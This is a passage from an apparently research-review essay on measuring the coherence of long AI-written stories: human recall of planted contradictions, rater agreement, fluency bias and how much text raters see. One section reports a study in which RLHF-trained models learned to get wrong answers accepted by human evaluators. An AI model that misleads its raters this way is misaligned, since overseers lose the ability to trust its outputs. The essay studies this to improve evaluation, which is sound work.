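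We can't extend the 64% to longer texts. FlawedFictions includes a second set of 200 fairy tales, which run from 1,200 to 4,000 words and average 2,703, but no students searched these for errors. Even confirming the planted errors was so demanding that paid annotators checked only a third of the longer stories, and the lead researcher checked the rest. Without a human baseline for this set, we can't tell how recall changes between two pages and ten, or over a whole novel.

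### How the models compared

The models answered the same question. In the table, "right place" is the combined score, which also requires identifying the correct sentences in faulty stories. A system that always reports no error scores 0.50 on it.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Right place | Accuracy on longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.68 | not tested |
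| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model call checking each report | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as accurate overall as the students, but it caught more of the faulty stories and wrongly flagged more of the sound ones. Models sometimes mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, or flagged magic in a fairy tale as an error.

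On the longer stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but its precision fell from 0.73 to 0.53, mainly because it flagged more coherent stories as flawed. People may decline differently. The students' mistakes were mostly oversights, so a longer text seems more likely to lower their recall than their precision, though nobody has tested this.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published FlawedFictions scores for the frontier models of 2026. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (December 2025), which describes training models on this task, still gave o3-mini's 63% as its example of what large commercial models could do. Newer models are probably much better. When Wan and Chen inserted pairs of contradictory statements into far longer stories, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found nearly all of them, though the researchers describe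 the statements as conspicuous and draw no conclusion about subtle errors.

### Searching for a fault and confirming one

The people who confirmed the planted errors had an easier job than the students. They saw the proposed error with an explanation and had to decide whether it was real. The researchers allowed five minutes a story for this, compared with 15 for searching.

The gap grows with length because a story of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could clash, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. At 16 words a sentence, an average FlawedFictions story has about 45 sentences and 990 pairs. A 2,703-word story has about 14,000 pairs, and a 9,000-word story has about 158,000. A rater given both sentences judges only one pair, and a rater given only the later sentence compares it with at most 561 others in the 9,000-word story.

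Ahuja and colleagues describe the number of possibilities as "at least quadratic", because some contradictions involve more than two statements. For example, a story might say that Marta leaves at noon, that the journey takes four hours, and that she arrives at two. Any two of these statements are compatible, but the three together are not. The 9,000-word story has more than 29 million groups of three sentences.

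These numbers measure an exhaustive check, not a reader's effort, since nobody reads by working through pairs. An exhaustive check also works badly if it ignores the rest of the story. The researchers tested a program that checked every ordered pair of sentences for a contradiction. It flagged all the faulty stories and nearly all the sound ones, and it located the planted error in only 2% of the faulty stories. "The door was locked" and "the door stood open" contradict each other only if nobody unlocked the door in between. So even a rater who has both passages may have to read the text between them, which is quick in a 700-word story and slow when the passages are 5,000 words apart.

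An evaluator can find out why a rater missed a planted contradiction by asking about it in two steps. After the rater has searched the whole story, the evaluator points to the later statement and asks whether it fits what came before. If the rater now objects, they remembered the earlier fact, or could find it again, but hadn't thought to check. If they still see nothing wrong, the evaluator shows them the earlier statement too. A rater who objects only then had probably forgotten the earlier fact or never taken it in, and one who still doesn't object disagrees that the two statements conflict. The evaluator should ask about some sound passages in the same way, or raters will learn to assume that every highlighted sentence is wrong.

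### Why careful readers miss contradictions

Psychologists have planted contradictions in texts for decades to study how people read. *Children’s comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* describes a well-known 1993 design by Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien, in which readers learn that Mary is a strict vegetarian and, a few sentences later, that she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Readers process the inconsistent sentence more slowly. *Learning from texts* takes this as evidence that the earlier fact becomes active again, but slowing down doesn't mean that readers notice the contradiction.

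In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 psychology students that some texts contained contradictions, worked through an example, and asked them to write down the numbers of the contradictory sentences with an explanation. Each student read three expository texts, two of which contained a contradiction. The contradictory sentences were adjacent and always came last in the text. Half the students read each text as a single paragraph, and half read the same paragraph after two introductory ones.

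The researchers also varied the wording. One paragraph describes how erratic public opinion has become. In one version, the last sentence explains "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it. In the other, the last sentence presents stability as a new conclusion, with the words "thus stabilizing political opinions". The table shows how many of the 47 students in each group missed the contradiction.

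| | Worded as something already known | Worded as something new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 5 (11%) | 15 (32%) |
| Three paragraphs | 17 (36%) | 29 (62%) |

Students missed far more of the contradictions when the text had two extra paragraphs, even though the contradictory sentences were no further apart. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a longer text offers more earlier ideas for a new sentence to connect to, so the reader is less likely to compare it with the sentence it contradicts. Tiredness or having more sentences to check might also have contributed. The students with longer texts were not simply more reluctant to report problems, because they also reported contradictions more often in versions that had none.

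The wording of a planted contradiction affects whether raters notice it. A phrase such as "this stability" prompts readers to look for the stability in the earlier text, where they don't find it, but a new conclusion doesn't prompt any search. An evaluator who words all the planted contradictions as references to known facts will probably overestimate how many natural contradictions raters would catch.

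Students' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a contradiction. Of the 29 who missed the newly worded contradiction at the end of three paragraphs, 24 rated their understanding 3 or 4 out of 4. Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they have understood until they encounter an obvious problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. Fluent AI prose probably contains few such problems.

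Before this experiment, the researchers had run two unpublished studies with a longer text, a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in visual perception. A sentence late in the text contradicted something readers could infer from the earlier part, and nobody warned them about it. In the first study, 92% of 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they understood the contradictory passage. In the second, the researchers asked readers to judge the passage in relation to the earlier text and interviewed them afterwards. None had noticed the contradiction, and 95% were confident that they understood. These studies are closer to an ordinary rating task than anything in FlawedFictions, but they are weak evidence about stories, because only 47% of the readers in the second study were confident about the middle passage, and someone who hasn't followed an argument can't see that a later sentence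 contradicts it.

Readers may also remove a contradiction without realising it. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many didn't notice the contradictions. When these readers later recalled the text, they often left out one or both of the statements or explained the contradiction away. Otero and Kintsch simulated this with a computer model of comprehension in which readers rely too heavily on their overall interpretation of a text or on their prior beliefs. As with scrambled stories, a rater may then score the repaired version instead of the original text.

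Raters can also make the opposite mistake and report a contradiction that isn't there. Richter and Singer (2017) note in their review that readers often fail to update their beliefs about a story's events when they should. If a story mentions in passing that workmen rebuilt the bridge at Orrin in August, a rater who doesn't take this in will report Marta's drive as an error.

### How rarely a reader meets an error

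Half of the FlawedFictions stories contain a contradiction, but recent models produce far fewer. Li and colleagues measured how often in ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for long stories. An LLM judge based on o4-mini looked for contradictions and related faults in each story, and the researchers divided the count by the length:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000).

They averaged this over each model's stories. Some of the results are below, with stories per error calculated from the average number of errors.

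| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words per story | Errors per story | Stories per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 | 11 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 | 5 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of detected errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long, so it had about one-seventh as many detected errors for the same length of text. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

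About one detected error appears in every eleven GPT-5 stories, which take roughly seven hours to read at 240 words a minute. Fifty stories would contain four or five errors, too few to estimate a rater's recall. An evaluator therefore has to plant errors to measure recall, even though raters will then see far more errors than they would in ordinary work.

Evaluators can at least model the planted errors on natural ones. Ahuja and colleagues found that models asked to shorten a fairy tale often left out an event on which a later one depended. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. The shortened version omitted the waking, so the dragon chased the prince when he should still have been asleep. Evaluators could also copy the positions of natural errors. For six of the seven error types that Li and colleagues analysed in detail, the average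 position of the original fact was between 20% and 24% of the way through the story, and that of the contradiction was between 34% and 49%. In a 9,000-word story, that would mean placing the fact near word 2,000 and the contradiction somewhere between words 3,100 and 4,400.

### The automatic checker and two novelists

The counts in ConStory-Bench depend on the checker's accuracy. Li and colleagues tested the checker on the planted errors described earlier (1,000 in 200 stories). Of its 622 reports, 550 matched a planted error, for a recall of 55.0% and a precision of 88.4%.

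The two professional novelists did far worse, finding an average of 138.5 errors each, or 13.9%, according to the results table. The text of the paper gives 171, which may include every error that at least one of them found. They did best on characterisation, with an average recall of 24.2%, and worst on factual details such as eye colour, names and numbers, with 6.8%. The checker found 62.5% of the errors in factual details. Readers who are following a plot have little reason to remember the colour of someone's eyes, so a rater's failure to report contradictions of this kind is very weak evidence that there are none.

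Li and colleagues conclude that automatic checking is more reliable than human judgement, but the novelists' working conditions make this comparison unfair. They earned $1 a story and finished all 200 in two days. For each error, they had to copy out both passages, choose among 19 subtypes and write an explanation. The model that wrote these stories averaged 5,424 words per story in the main benchmark. At that length, 200 stories would take 75 hours to read, which is more than the 48 hours in two days, so either the stories were much shorter or the novelists skimmed them.

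The novelists also reported only about one error per story, although each story contained five on average. Perhaps they moved on after finding one. If each of their correct reports came from a different story, they found at least one error in 69% of the stories, close to the students' 64% in FlawedFictions. That 69% is a maximum, and we can't tell how close they came to it. The difference between 14% and 64% may be due as much to pay, time and the method of counting as to the readers' ability.

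Some of the checker's 72 reports that matched no planted error were probably correct, because the model that wrote the stories makes errors of its own. In the main benchmark, the checker found 0.27 errors per story by that model, which would come to 54 in 200 stories. The same applies to the novelists' unmatched reports, so the precision figures for both may be too low.

The real error rate in GPT-5's stories may therefore be higher than 0.09 per story. If the checker finds 55% of natural errors, as it did with planted ones, and makes no false reports, the rate is about 0.16, or one error in six stories. A reader would still read almost four hours of text for each error. A reader with the novelists' recall of 13.9% would need about 28 hours to find one.

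## Asking for an overall score and what that score reflects

Most evaluations use whole-output rating, in which the rater reads the complete text and scores its coherence, usually from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two texts. Few ask raters to search for contradictions. Whole-output rating adds little to the reading time and produces a result for every text, whether or not the rater found a fault. But a score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the rater checked how a story's parts fit together or simply liked the prose.

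### How closely raters agree

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) presents HANNA, a set of 1,056 human-rated stories that several later studies reuse. For each of 96 prompts, the set has one story by a person and ten by different language systems, the best of which were versions of GPT-2. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored each story from 1 to 5 for coherence, defined as how much the story makes sense, and for five other criteria. The researchers based the pay on 90 to 120 seconds per task. At 240 words a minute, a rater could read 360 to 480 words in that time, so either the texts were short or the raters had to skim.

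The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the average of three ratings comes from differences between the stories. The rest comes from the raters and from chance. For coherence it was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.48. Only surprise was lower, at 0.28, while complexity reached 0.56. If one rater's score has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

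kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A value of 0.29 for three raters therefore implies about 0.12 for one, and an evaluator would need about 30 such raters per story to reach 0.8.

One machine-written story in HANNA describes hell first as a place and then as a young man lying unconscious on his floor. Its three coherence scores were 5, 2 and 4, the same as those of the human-written story for that prompt.

Raters can disagree just as much when the question is specifically about contradictions. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged 200 retold stories of only a few sentences each. One criterion, "logical", was whether the text was free of events that contradict its own logic. Another, "rational", was whether the events connect causally and in context. The intraclass correlation for the average of the three annotators' ratings was 0.36 for "logical" and 0.67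 for "rational". If most retellings were free of contradictions, the "logical" ratings would have had little variation, which alone could have lowered their correlation.

The annotators also had defensible reasons to disagree. In one retelling, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks round the shop for something else he can afford. One annotator gave this the lowest score for logic, since a person with no money can afford nothing. Another gave it the highest, reasoning that Evan had forgotten the large sum for the bicycle but still had his everyday money. If three people can't agree on whether neighbouring sentences contradict each other, we shouldn't expect a coherence score for a novel to settle such disagreements.

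Professional raters who shared a reference point agreed more closely. *EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) had four screenwriters rate stories that versions of a small language model wrote for HANNA-style prompts. Correlations between pairs of screenwriters' coherence scores for single stories ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. The researchers told the screenwriters to use HANNA's existing human ratings as a benchmark, which probably brought their scores closer together, so expertise may not fully explain their agreement.

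The available figures for texts of many thousands of words come from people choosing between two texts. In *STORYTELLER* (2025), native English speakers compared stories from a new story-writing system with stories from six other systems, and at least two people judged each pair. They chose the story they preferred overall, so their agreement isn't specifically about coherence. In *Planning Beyond Text*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2026) recruited five screenwriters for a study of a system that plans scripts as graphs of events and characters.

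| Study | Raters | Length of text | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhun and colleagues | 3 online workers per story | probably a few hundred words | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation 0.29 (average of three) |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 annotators | a few sentences | Logic, 1 to 3 | Intraclass correlation 0.36 (average of three) |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 screenwriters | short stories | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Correlation 0.50 to 0.63 (pairs of raters) |
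| *STORYTELLER* | at least 2 native speakers per pair | about 7,600 words against 1,100 to 7,300 | Overall preference | Cohen's kappa 0.59 to 0.85 |
| Gu and colleagues | 5 screenwriters | about 10,000 words per script | Better of two scripts | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 |

Agreement appears to rise with length here, but the measures aren't interchangeable, and choosing between two texts is a different task from scoring one. A harsh rater and a generous one give different scores to the same story but can still agree on which of two stories is better. When Wang and colleagues re-analysed HANNA, agreement was 0.484 for coherence scores and 0.590 for the differences between two stories' scores. They don't name the statistic, so neither number can be compared with the 0.29. HANNA's raters also scored each story separately, whereas someone comparing two 10,000-word scripts has to remember both, which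 could cancel the advantage of comparing them.

### What two raters may be agreeing about

The paired stories in *STORYTELLER* differed greatly in length. Its own stories averaged 7,594 words, and the raters agreed most when the competing system's stories were much shorter.

| Rival system | Average words | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,076 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,578 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 72B | 5,173 | 0.81 |
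| LongWriter (GLM-4 9B) | 5,191 | 0.66 |
| LongWriter (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5,659 | 0.60 |
| DOC v2 | 7,323 | 0.59 |

Qwen2 is the one system out of order, and its stories contained repeated paragraphs. Raters therefore agreed most when the two stories differed in something they could see almost at once. Two people who always chose the longer story would agree perfectly on the comparisons with GPT-4o without reading either text. There is no evidence that these raters did so, and a longer story can be better for good reasons, such as fuller characters. Six averages also can't separate length from everything else that varied between the systems. Still, the kappa of 0.85 is weak evidence that readers can agree on the structure of a 7,600-word story. The kappa of 0.59 against DOC v2, whose stories were about as long, is more informative, although it still measures agreement on preference.

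Gu and colleagues avoided most of this problem because all four of their systems wrote scripts averaging between 9,700 and 10,300 words. Their "narrative" criterion covers plot continuity and logical consistency, but they report one kappa for the whole human evaluation, so the agreement could be mainly on characterisation or suspense. They don't specify whether the screenwriters compared full scripts or the summaries that the study's LLM judge compared. Two full scripts take about 80 minutes to read. Summaries are much faster to read but may leave out the details that contradict each other.

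### Why averages agree better than single scores

The four screenwriters' ratings of the coherence of single stories correlated at 0.50 to 0.63, while their average scores for the models correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These averages seem to cover all six criteria, which may contribute to the difference, but averaging alone raises correlations considerably.

Suppose a story's score is the sum of the system's usual quality, the amount by which this story is better or worse than usual, and the rater's error. Let the variances of these parts be V_m, V_s and V_e. If two raters score the same n stories from each system, the expected correlation between their averages is

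(V_m + V_s/n) / (V_m + V_s/n + V_e/n).

With variances of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, two raters' scores correlate at 0.55 on single stories. When their scores are averaged over 20 stories per system, the correlation rises to about 0.91. Averaging cancels most of the raters' individual errors and preserves the differences between systems, so the correlation rises even though neither rater has become better at judging a story.

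Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. If every rater adds half a point for polished prose, the average score for a system that writes polished prose will be half a point too high, however many stories they read. A contradiction between chapters 2 and 19 won't lower the average if every rater misses it.

Wang and colleagues also report average scores for only four models. With four data points, two sets of random scores would correlate above 0.9 about once in twenty tries. A high correlation is even easier to obtain here because one model was clearly worse than the others, averaging 3.61 for coherence while the other three averaged 4.34, 4.26 and 4.25. The published averages are all multiples of 1/80, which fits four raters scoring 20 stories from each model. With that many ratings and a standard deviation of about 0.7, the 0.09 gap between the highest and lowest of those three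 could easily arise by chance. The screenwriters could identify the weakest model, but their scores don't show how the other three rank for coherence.

Chhun and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 72 automatic measures with the human scores. The highest correlation with coherence was 0.88 for whole systems and 0.38 for single stories. The 0.38 came from a simple count of repeated phrases, which wasn't reliably better than the next measures. A reader can notice repetition on any page, but counting it doesn't measure whether the end of a story is consistent with its beginning.

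Coherence scores also overlap with scores for other qualities. In HANNA, coherence and engagement were the most closely correlated criteria, with a rank correlation of 0.62 for single stories. The overlap was larger for whole systems, which tended to do well or badly on every criterion. Readers may find a story engaging because it makes sense, or they may rate it as coherent because it engaged them. We can't tell from correlations which happens more, so we need experiments that change one quality and leave the others alone.

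### Fluency, confidence and style

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer in a more or less assertive style, and in simpler or more complex language. They then compared the errors that online raters reported with those they had found in their own careful annotation. Raters found fewer of the factual errors in assertive answers, because a confident tone made the answers look more accurate than they were. When scoring overall quality, raters also gave little weight to factual errors.

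This experiment used short answers and focused mainly on facts, so we can't tell from it how much a confident tone would add to the coherence score of a long report. The same mechanism could well apply to long reports, since a rater has to feel some doubt before checking an earlier page. The style changes came from generating new outputs rather than editing a fixed text, so the comparison with the researchers' annotation was necessary.

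Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly or that a model of their ratings predicts they would. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer to a question about a long passage, or a solution to a programming problem, was correct. After the training, people approved more of the outputs, but the models weren't better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

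In the reading task, the long text was the passage rather than the model's answer, and people judged correctness rather than coherence. The time limit probably made errors easier to miss. Even so, the result matters for using coherence scores as a training target. A contradiction that no rater notices doesn't lower the score, while smoother prose may raise it. Training would then improve the prose and leave the contradiction in place, and people could mistake the higher scores for progress.

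These experiments used older models, so their effect sizes may not hold for 2026 models. Newer models write more convincingly, which could make errors harder to find, but they also make fewer errors on tasks of this size.

Different readers seem to respond to different features. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analysed five sets of ratings covering 1,471 stories and 101 raters. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary range and shifts in emotion, and trained a separate statistical model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to theme development, rhetorical variety and how emotion changes through the story.

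This may explain why studies of AI fiction reach opposite conclusions, with lay readers often preferring the AI stories and critics the human ones. It doesn't show that experts are better at noticing contradictions, because the study was correlational and the researchers added together each reader's scores for every criterion, so they were predicting general preference. Their coherence features measure things like how similar neighbouring sentences are and how characters recur from sentence to sentence, so they would barely change if Marta drove over a bridge that burned down 9,000 words earlier.

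### An experiment on long stories

An evaluator could measure how much fluency affects coherence scores in long texts by preparing four versions of a 9,000-word story. Two are coherent, and two contain the same contradiction between passages that are far apart. One version in each pair has plain, slightly awkward prose. An editor has polished the other sentence by sentence, adding little length and keeping every fact, every event and the order of scenes. Each rater scores the coherence of one version. The averages below are invented to show how to read the results.

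| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Sound story | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Story with a distant contradiction | 3.3 | 4.1 |

In this example, polishing adds 0.4 to the score of a sound story even though its structure is the same. The contradiction lowers the score by 0.5 in plain prose but by only 0.1 in polished prose, so fluency also hides most of the fault. If the contradiction had lowered the score by 0.5 in both cases, the evaluator could still compare stories with equally good prose.

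The screenwriters' ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so an evaluator needs about 130 readings of each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 between their ratings. Detecting a difference of the same size between the two drops in rating caused by the contradiction takes about 260 readings of each version. Most studies of long texts collect far fewer, and could easily miss small effects of style.

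Length needs a separate comparison. The evaluator can add scenes that are consistent with the story but change nothing in it, and place them after both contradictory passages. This makes the story longer without moving the passages further apart. If the scenes went between the passages, a change in the score could come from either the extra length or raters forgetting the first passage.

### Spotting a machine is a different task

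Researchers used to evaluate generated text by asking people whether a human or a machine had written it. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested this with stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained raters were right about 58% of the time for GPT-2 and about 50% of the time for GPT-3, where they did no better than guessing. Short training with instructions or examples raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at most, and the gain wasn't consistent across the three kinds of text. Raters often cited grammar, spelling and style when explaining their choices.

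Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) made the task into a game in *Real or Fake Text?*. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and had to say where the writing changed from human to machine. They chose the exact sentence about 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Detecting AI text and judging coherence are separate abilities, though they overlapped with these older models because poor coherence was often a clue to machine authorship. A rater may recognise a chatbot's favourite phrase in a story whose plot is sound. Another may reasonably take a contradictory story for human work, since human writers make such mistakes too. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, moved Dr Watson's wound from his shoulder to his leg. Players in the boundary game could also rely on a sudden change between neighbouring sentences, which a story written entirely by one model doesn't have,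 even if its last chapter contradicts its first. So detection results, whether good or near chance like those of 2021, don't show whether a rater can judge coherence.

### Not minding a fault and not noticing it

A coherence score that barely drops when a story contradicts itself can still be accurate. Few readers mind that Watson's wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another, and a score that fell sharply because of it would describe the stories badly. If an evaluation is meant to predict whether readers will enjoy a novel, faults that they notice and forgive should count for little. A list of contradictions would then be useful only to someone checking continuity.

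This defence works only if the raters knew about the fault. A reader who never noticed that the bridge had burned down hasn't forgiven the error when Marta drives across it, but gives the same score as a reader who noticed and forgave it, so an evaluator has to collect more than the score.

Raters could make notes as they read, score the story, and then score it again after being shown the two contradictory passages. Suppose 100 raters read Marta's story and give it a high score. Twenty noted the contradiction and scored the story highly anyway, so they didn't mind it. The other 80 didn't note it. When they see the passages, 30 of them keep their score, which suggests that the fault wouldn't have mattered to them, and 50 lower it. For those 50, the original score left out something they themselves consider a fault.

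Some of the 50 may lower the score only because the evaluator seems to expect it, so the test also needs to show some raters two compatible passages. If 15% of those raters also lower their scores, about 12 of the 80 would probably have done so without a real contradiction, which leaves about 38 of the 50.

Reasons that raters give afterwards can't replace the notes. Liu and colleagues collected some of their annotators' reasons after the ratings, so the annotator who said Evan had everyday money may have thought of that while reading, or only when asked to defend the score.

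The evaluator can also vary how serious the planted fault is. In one version, a minor character's eyes change colour. In another, Marta reaches her brother by a bridge that no longer exists, and the ending depends on her crossing it. If raters lower their scores for the bridge but not for the eyes, they are probably weighing faults by importance. If they lower them for neither, and most of them object to the bridge once they see the two conflicting passages, then those raters had missed a fault that ruins the ending when they gave the story a high score.

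## Choosing how much to show and what unit to score

How likely raters are to notice a fault depends partly on how much of the output they see and whether they judge it as a whole or in parts. Translation researchers have studied the first factor closely because for years they asked raters to judge single sentences in random order.

### Single sentences or whole documents

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues reported that a system for translating Chinese news into English had reached parity with professional translators. Their raters had judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that the missing context had hidden a difference. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), they showed professional translators the same human and machine translations as single sentences and as whole articles. The translators chose the better version or called a tie. Four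 compared how well each version conveyed the Chinese (adequacy), and four others saw only the English and chose the better text (fluency).

| Question | What raters saw | Choices for the human version, without ties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 of 189 | 46% |
| Adequacy | Article | 104 of 178 | 58% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 of 172 | 62% |
| Fluency | Article | 99 of 143 | 69% |

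For adequacy, raters had no reliable preference when they saw sentences but preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. This change is about two and a half standard errors if we treat the judgements as independent. The change for fluency is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. For fluency, raters chose the human version about half the time in both conditions, but with whole articles they chose the machine version less often and called more ties.

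One six-sentence article shows how context can change a verdict. It described a new app, whose name the human translator always gave as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation had "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" has little reason to object, but in the full article the app looks like three different apps. Läubli and colleagues found this example among articles for which the sentence judgements were mixed but raters strongly preferred the human version as a whole.

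The system they tested translated each sentence separately, so it was especially likely to make this kind of mistake. A current language model that writes a whole article at once should keep names consistent more easily. The articles also averaged only eight sentences. The experiment is good evidence for showing raters a page instead of a sentence, but we can't infer from it how much they gain from seeing 9,000 words. Even on these short texts, agreement between raters was low, with kappas from 0.13 to 0.32.

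Läubli and colleagues also used a check that would suit much longer outputs. In some items they scrambled the words of one version but left the first and last tenth intact, so that a rater who read only the beginning and end would miss the scrambling. They excluded the judgements of one rater who did badly on the scrambled articles and hired a replacement.

### What raters do with the extra context

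The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) changed its rating screens between 2019 and 2020. In 2019, raters saw one segment at a time, usually a sentence, and couldn't go back. After the last segment, they scored the whole document. In 2020, they saw the whole document on one scrollable page and could change any segment score until they finished. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared the two years, each with more than 1,200 annotators.

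Scoring 200 segments took about 111 minutes with the new screen and 66 with the old one, an increase of 68%. The increase was larger for long documents (74%) than for short ones (37%), which suggests that raters read the context. Agreement on document scores rose from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.33, where scores within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale counted as agreement. Agreement on the average of the segment scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39. The texts and translation systems also changed between the years, so the new screen may not have caused either change in agreement.

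Raters could now revise earlier scores after reading later sentences, but they changed only 1.9% of them. They spent an average of six seconds on the document score, half as long as in 2019. The document score correlated at 0.92 with the average of the segment scores, and Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that evaluators might drop it. That may be reasonable for translation quality. But a rater who scores every sentence and then spends six seconds on the document has probably just averaged their impressions of the sentences. Evaluators who want a separate judgement of how the parts fit together need to ask a separate question about it and give raters time to answer.

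### Judging a text by its first 35 words

Some recent evaluations still show raters much less than a page. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) compared twelve models, most of them diffusion language models, which refine many positions in a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Nine raters saw the first 35 words of two texts and chose the more fluent, natural and coherent one. The full texts were 1,024 tokens, or roughly 670 words, so the raters saw about 5% of each.

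The researchers turned 300 of these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which wins raise a player's rating. Two models, ELF-M (1628) and Plaid (1594), finished above real web text (1555). Four LLM judges read the full texts and all ranked the real text first. The models' faults may appear only after the opening, but the human raters and LLM judges differed in more than how much they read. ELF-M's 73-point lead over real text corresponds to winning about 60% of the time, which could easily be chance when each source took part in only 41 to 49 human comparisons. To isolate the effect of length, the same raters would have to judge both openings and full texts.

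Franca and Tong call their procedure "naturally blind to long-range narrative coherence" and explain that they used short openings to keep raters attentive across 78 possible pairings. But raters could have read the full texts in this study. At 240 words a minute, two texts take about five and a half minutes to read, so 300 comparisons would take each of the nine raters about three hours. With 9,000-word stories, the same number of comparisons would take 375 hours in total, or about 42 hours per rater, which is a much stronger reason to use excerpts.

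Longer excerpts help less than one might expect. Suppose that two conflicting passages are d words apart in a text of L words, and a rater sees a random excerpt of w words. Unless the passages are near the beginning or end of the text, the chance that the excerpt contains both is

(w − d) / (L − w),

or zero if the excerpt is shorter than the gap. Take an excerpt of 3,000 words from a 9,000-word story. At the average gap that Li and colleagues found for confusions of perspective, about 420 words, the excerpt contains both passages 43% of the time. At their average gap for geographical contradictions, about 2,800 words, the chance is 3%. Excerpts are therefore fine for judging fluency and local coherence, but a good score for an excerpt provides no evidence about faults that span more text than it contains.

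### Scoring clause by clause

Raters who have the whole output can still judge it as a whole or in parts. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom et al., 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words. Only 44 included human evaluation of such summaries, and 37 of those used a single judgement of the whole summary. *LONGEVAL* compared this with unit-level annotation, in which raters judge small parts of an output and the evaluator combines the answers.

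They were measuring faithfulness, which is whether the source document supports what the summary states. They split 120 summaries at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced single clauses. Three raters marked each clause as faithful or unfaithful, and a summary's score was

faithful clauses / all clauses.

The two sets of summaries covered science-fiction stories (SQuALITY) and biomedical articles (PubMed). For half of the machine-written PubMed summaries, the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale, where a lower number means closer agreement.

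| Summaries | One score for the summary | Average of clause judgements |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The SQuALITY result is the most striking but the hardest to interpret, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study with different raters. For PubMed, Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement themselves, and the improvement was smaller. Part of the improvement also comes from the difference in scoring scales. If two raters disagree about one clause out of 20, their scores differ by 5 points out of 100, whereas one step on a five-point scale is worth at least 20. Still, the clause scores were more useful. On PubMed, they reduced the uncertainty in estimated correlations with automatic measures from 0.35 to 0.15, and both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

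Judging every clause is slow, so the researchers also calculated scores from a random half of the clauses. The resulting rankings of summaries had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 (Kendall's tau) with the rankings from the full set, although the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. The correlation somewhat overstates how well the shortcut works, because the full scores include the same judgements as the half-scores.

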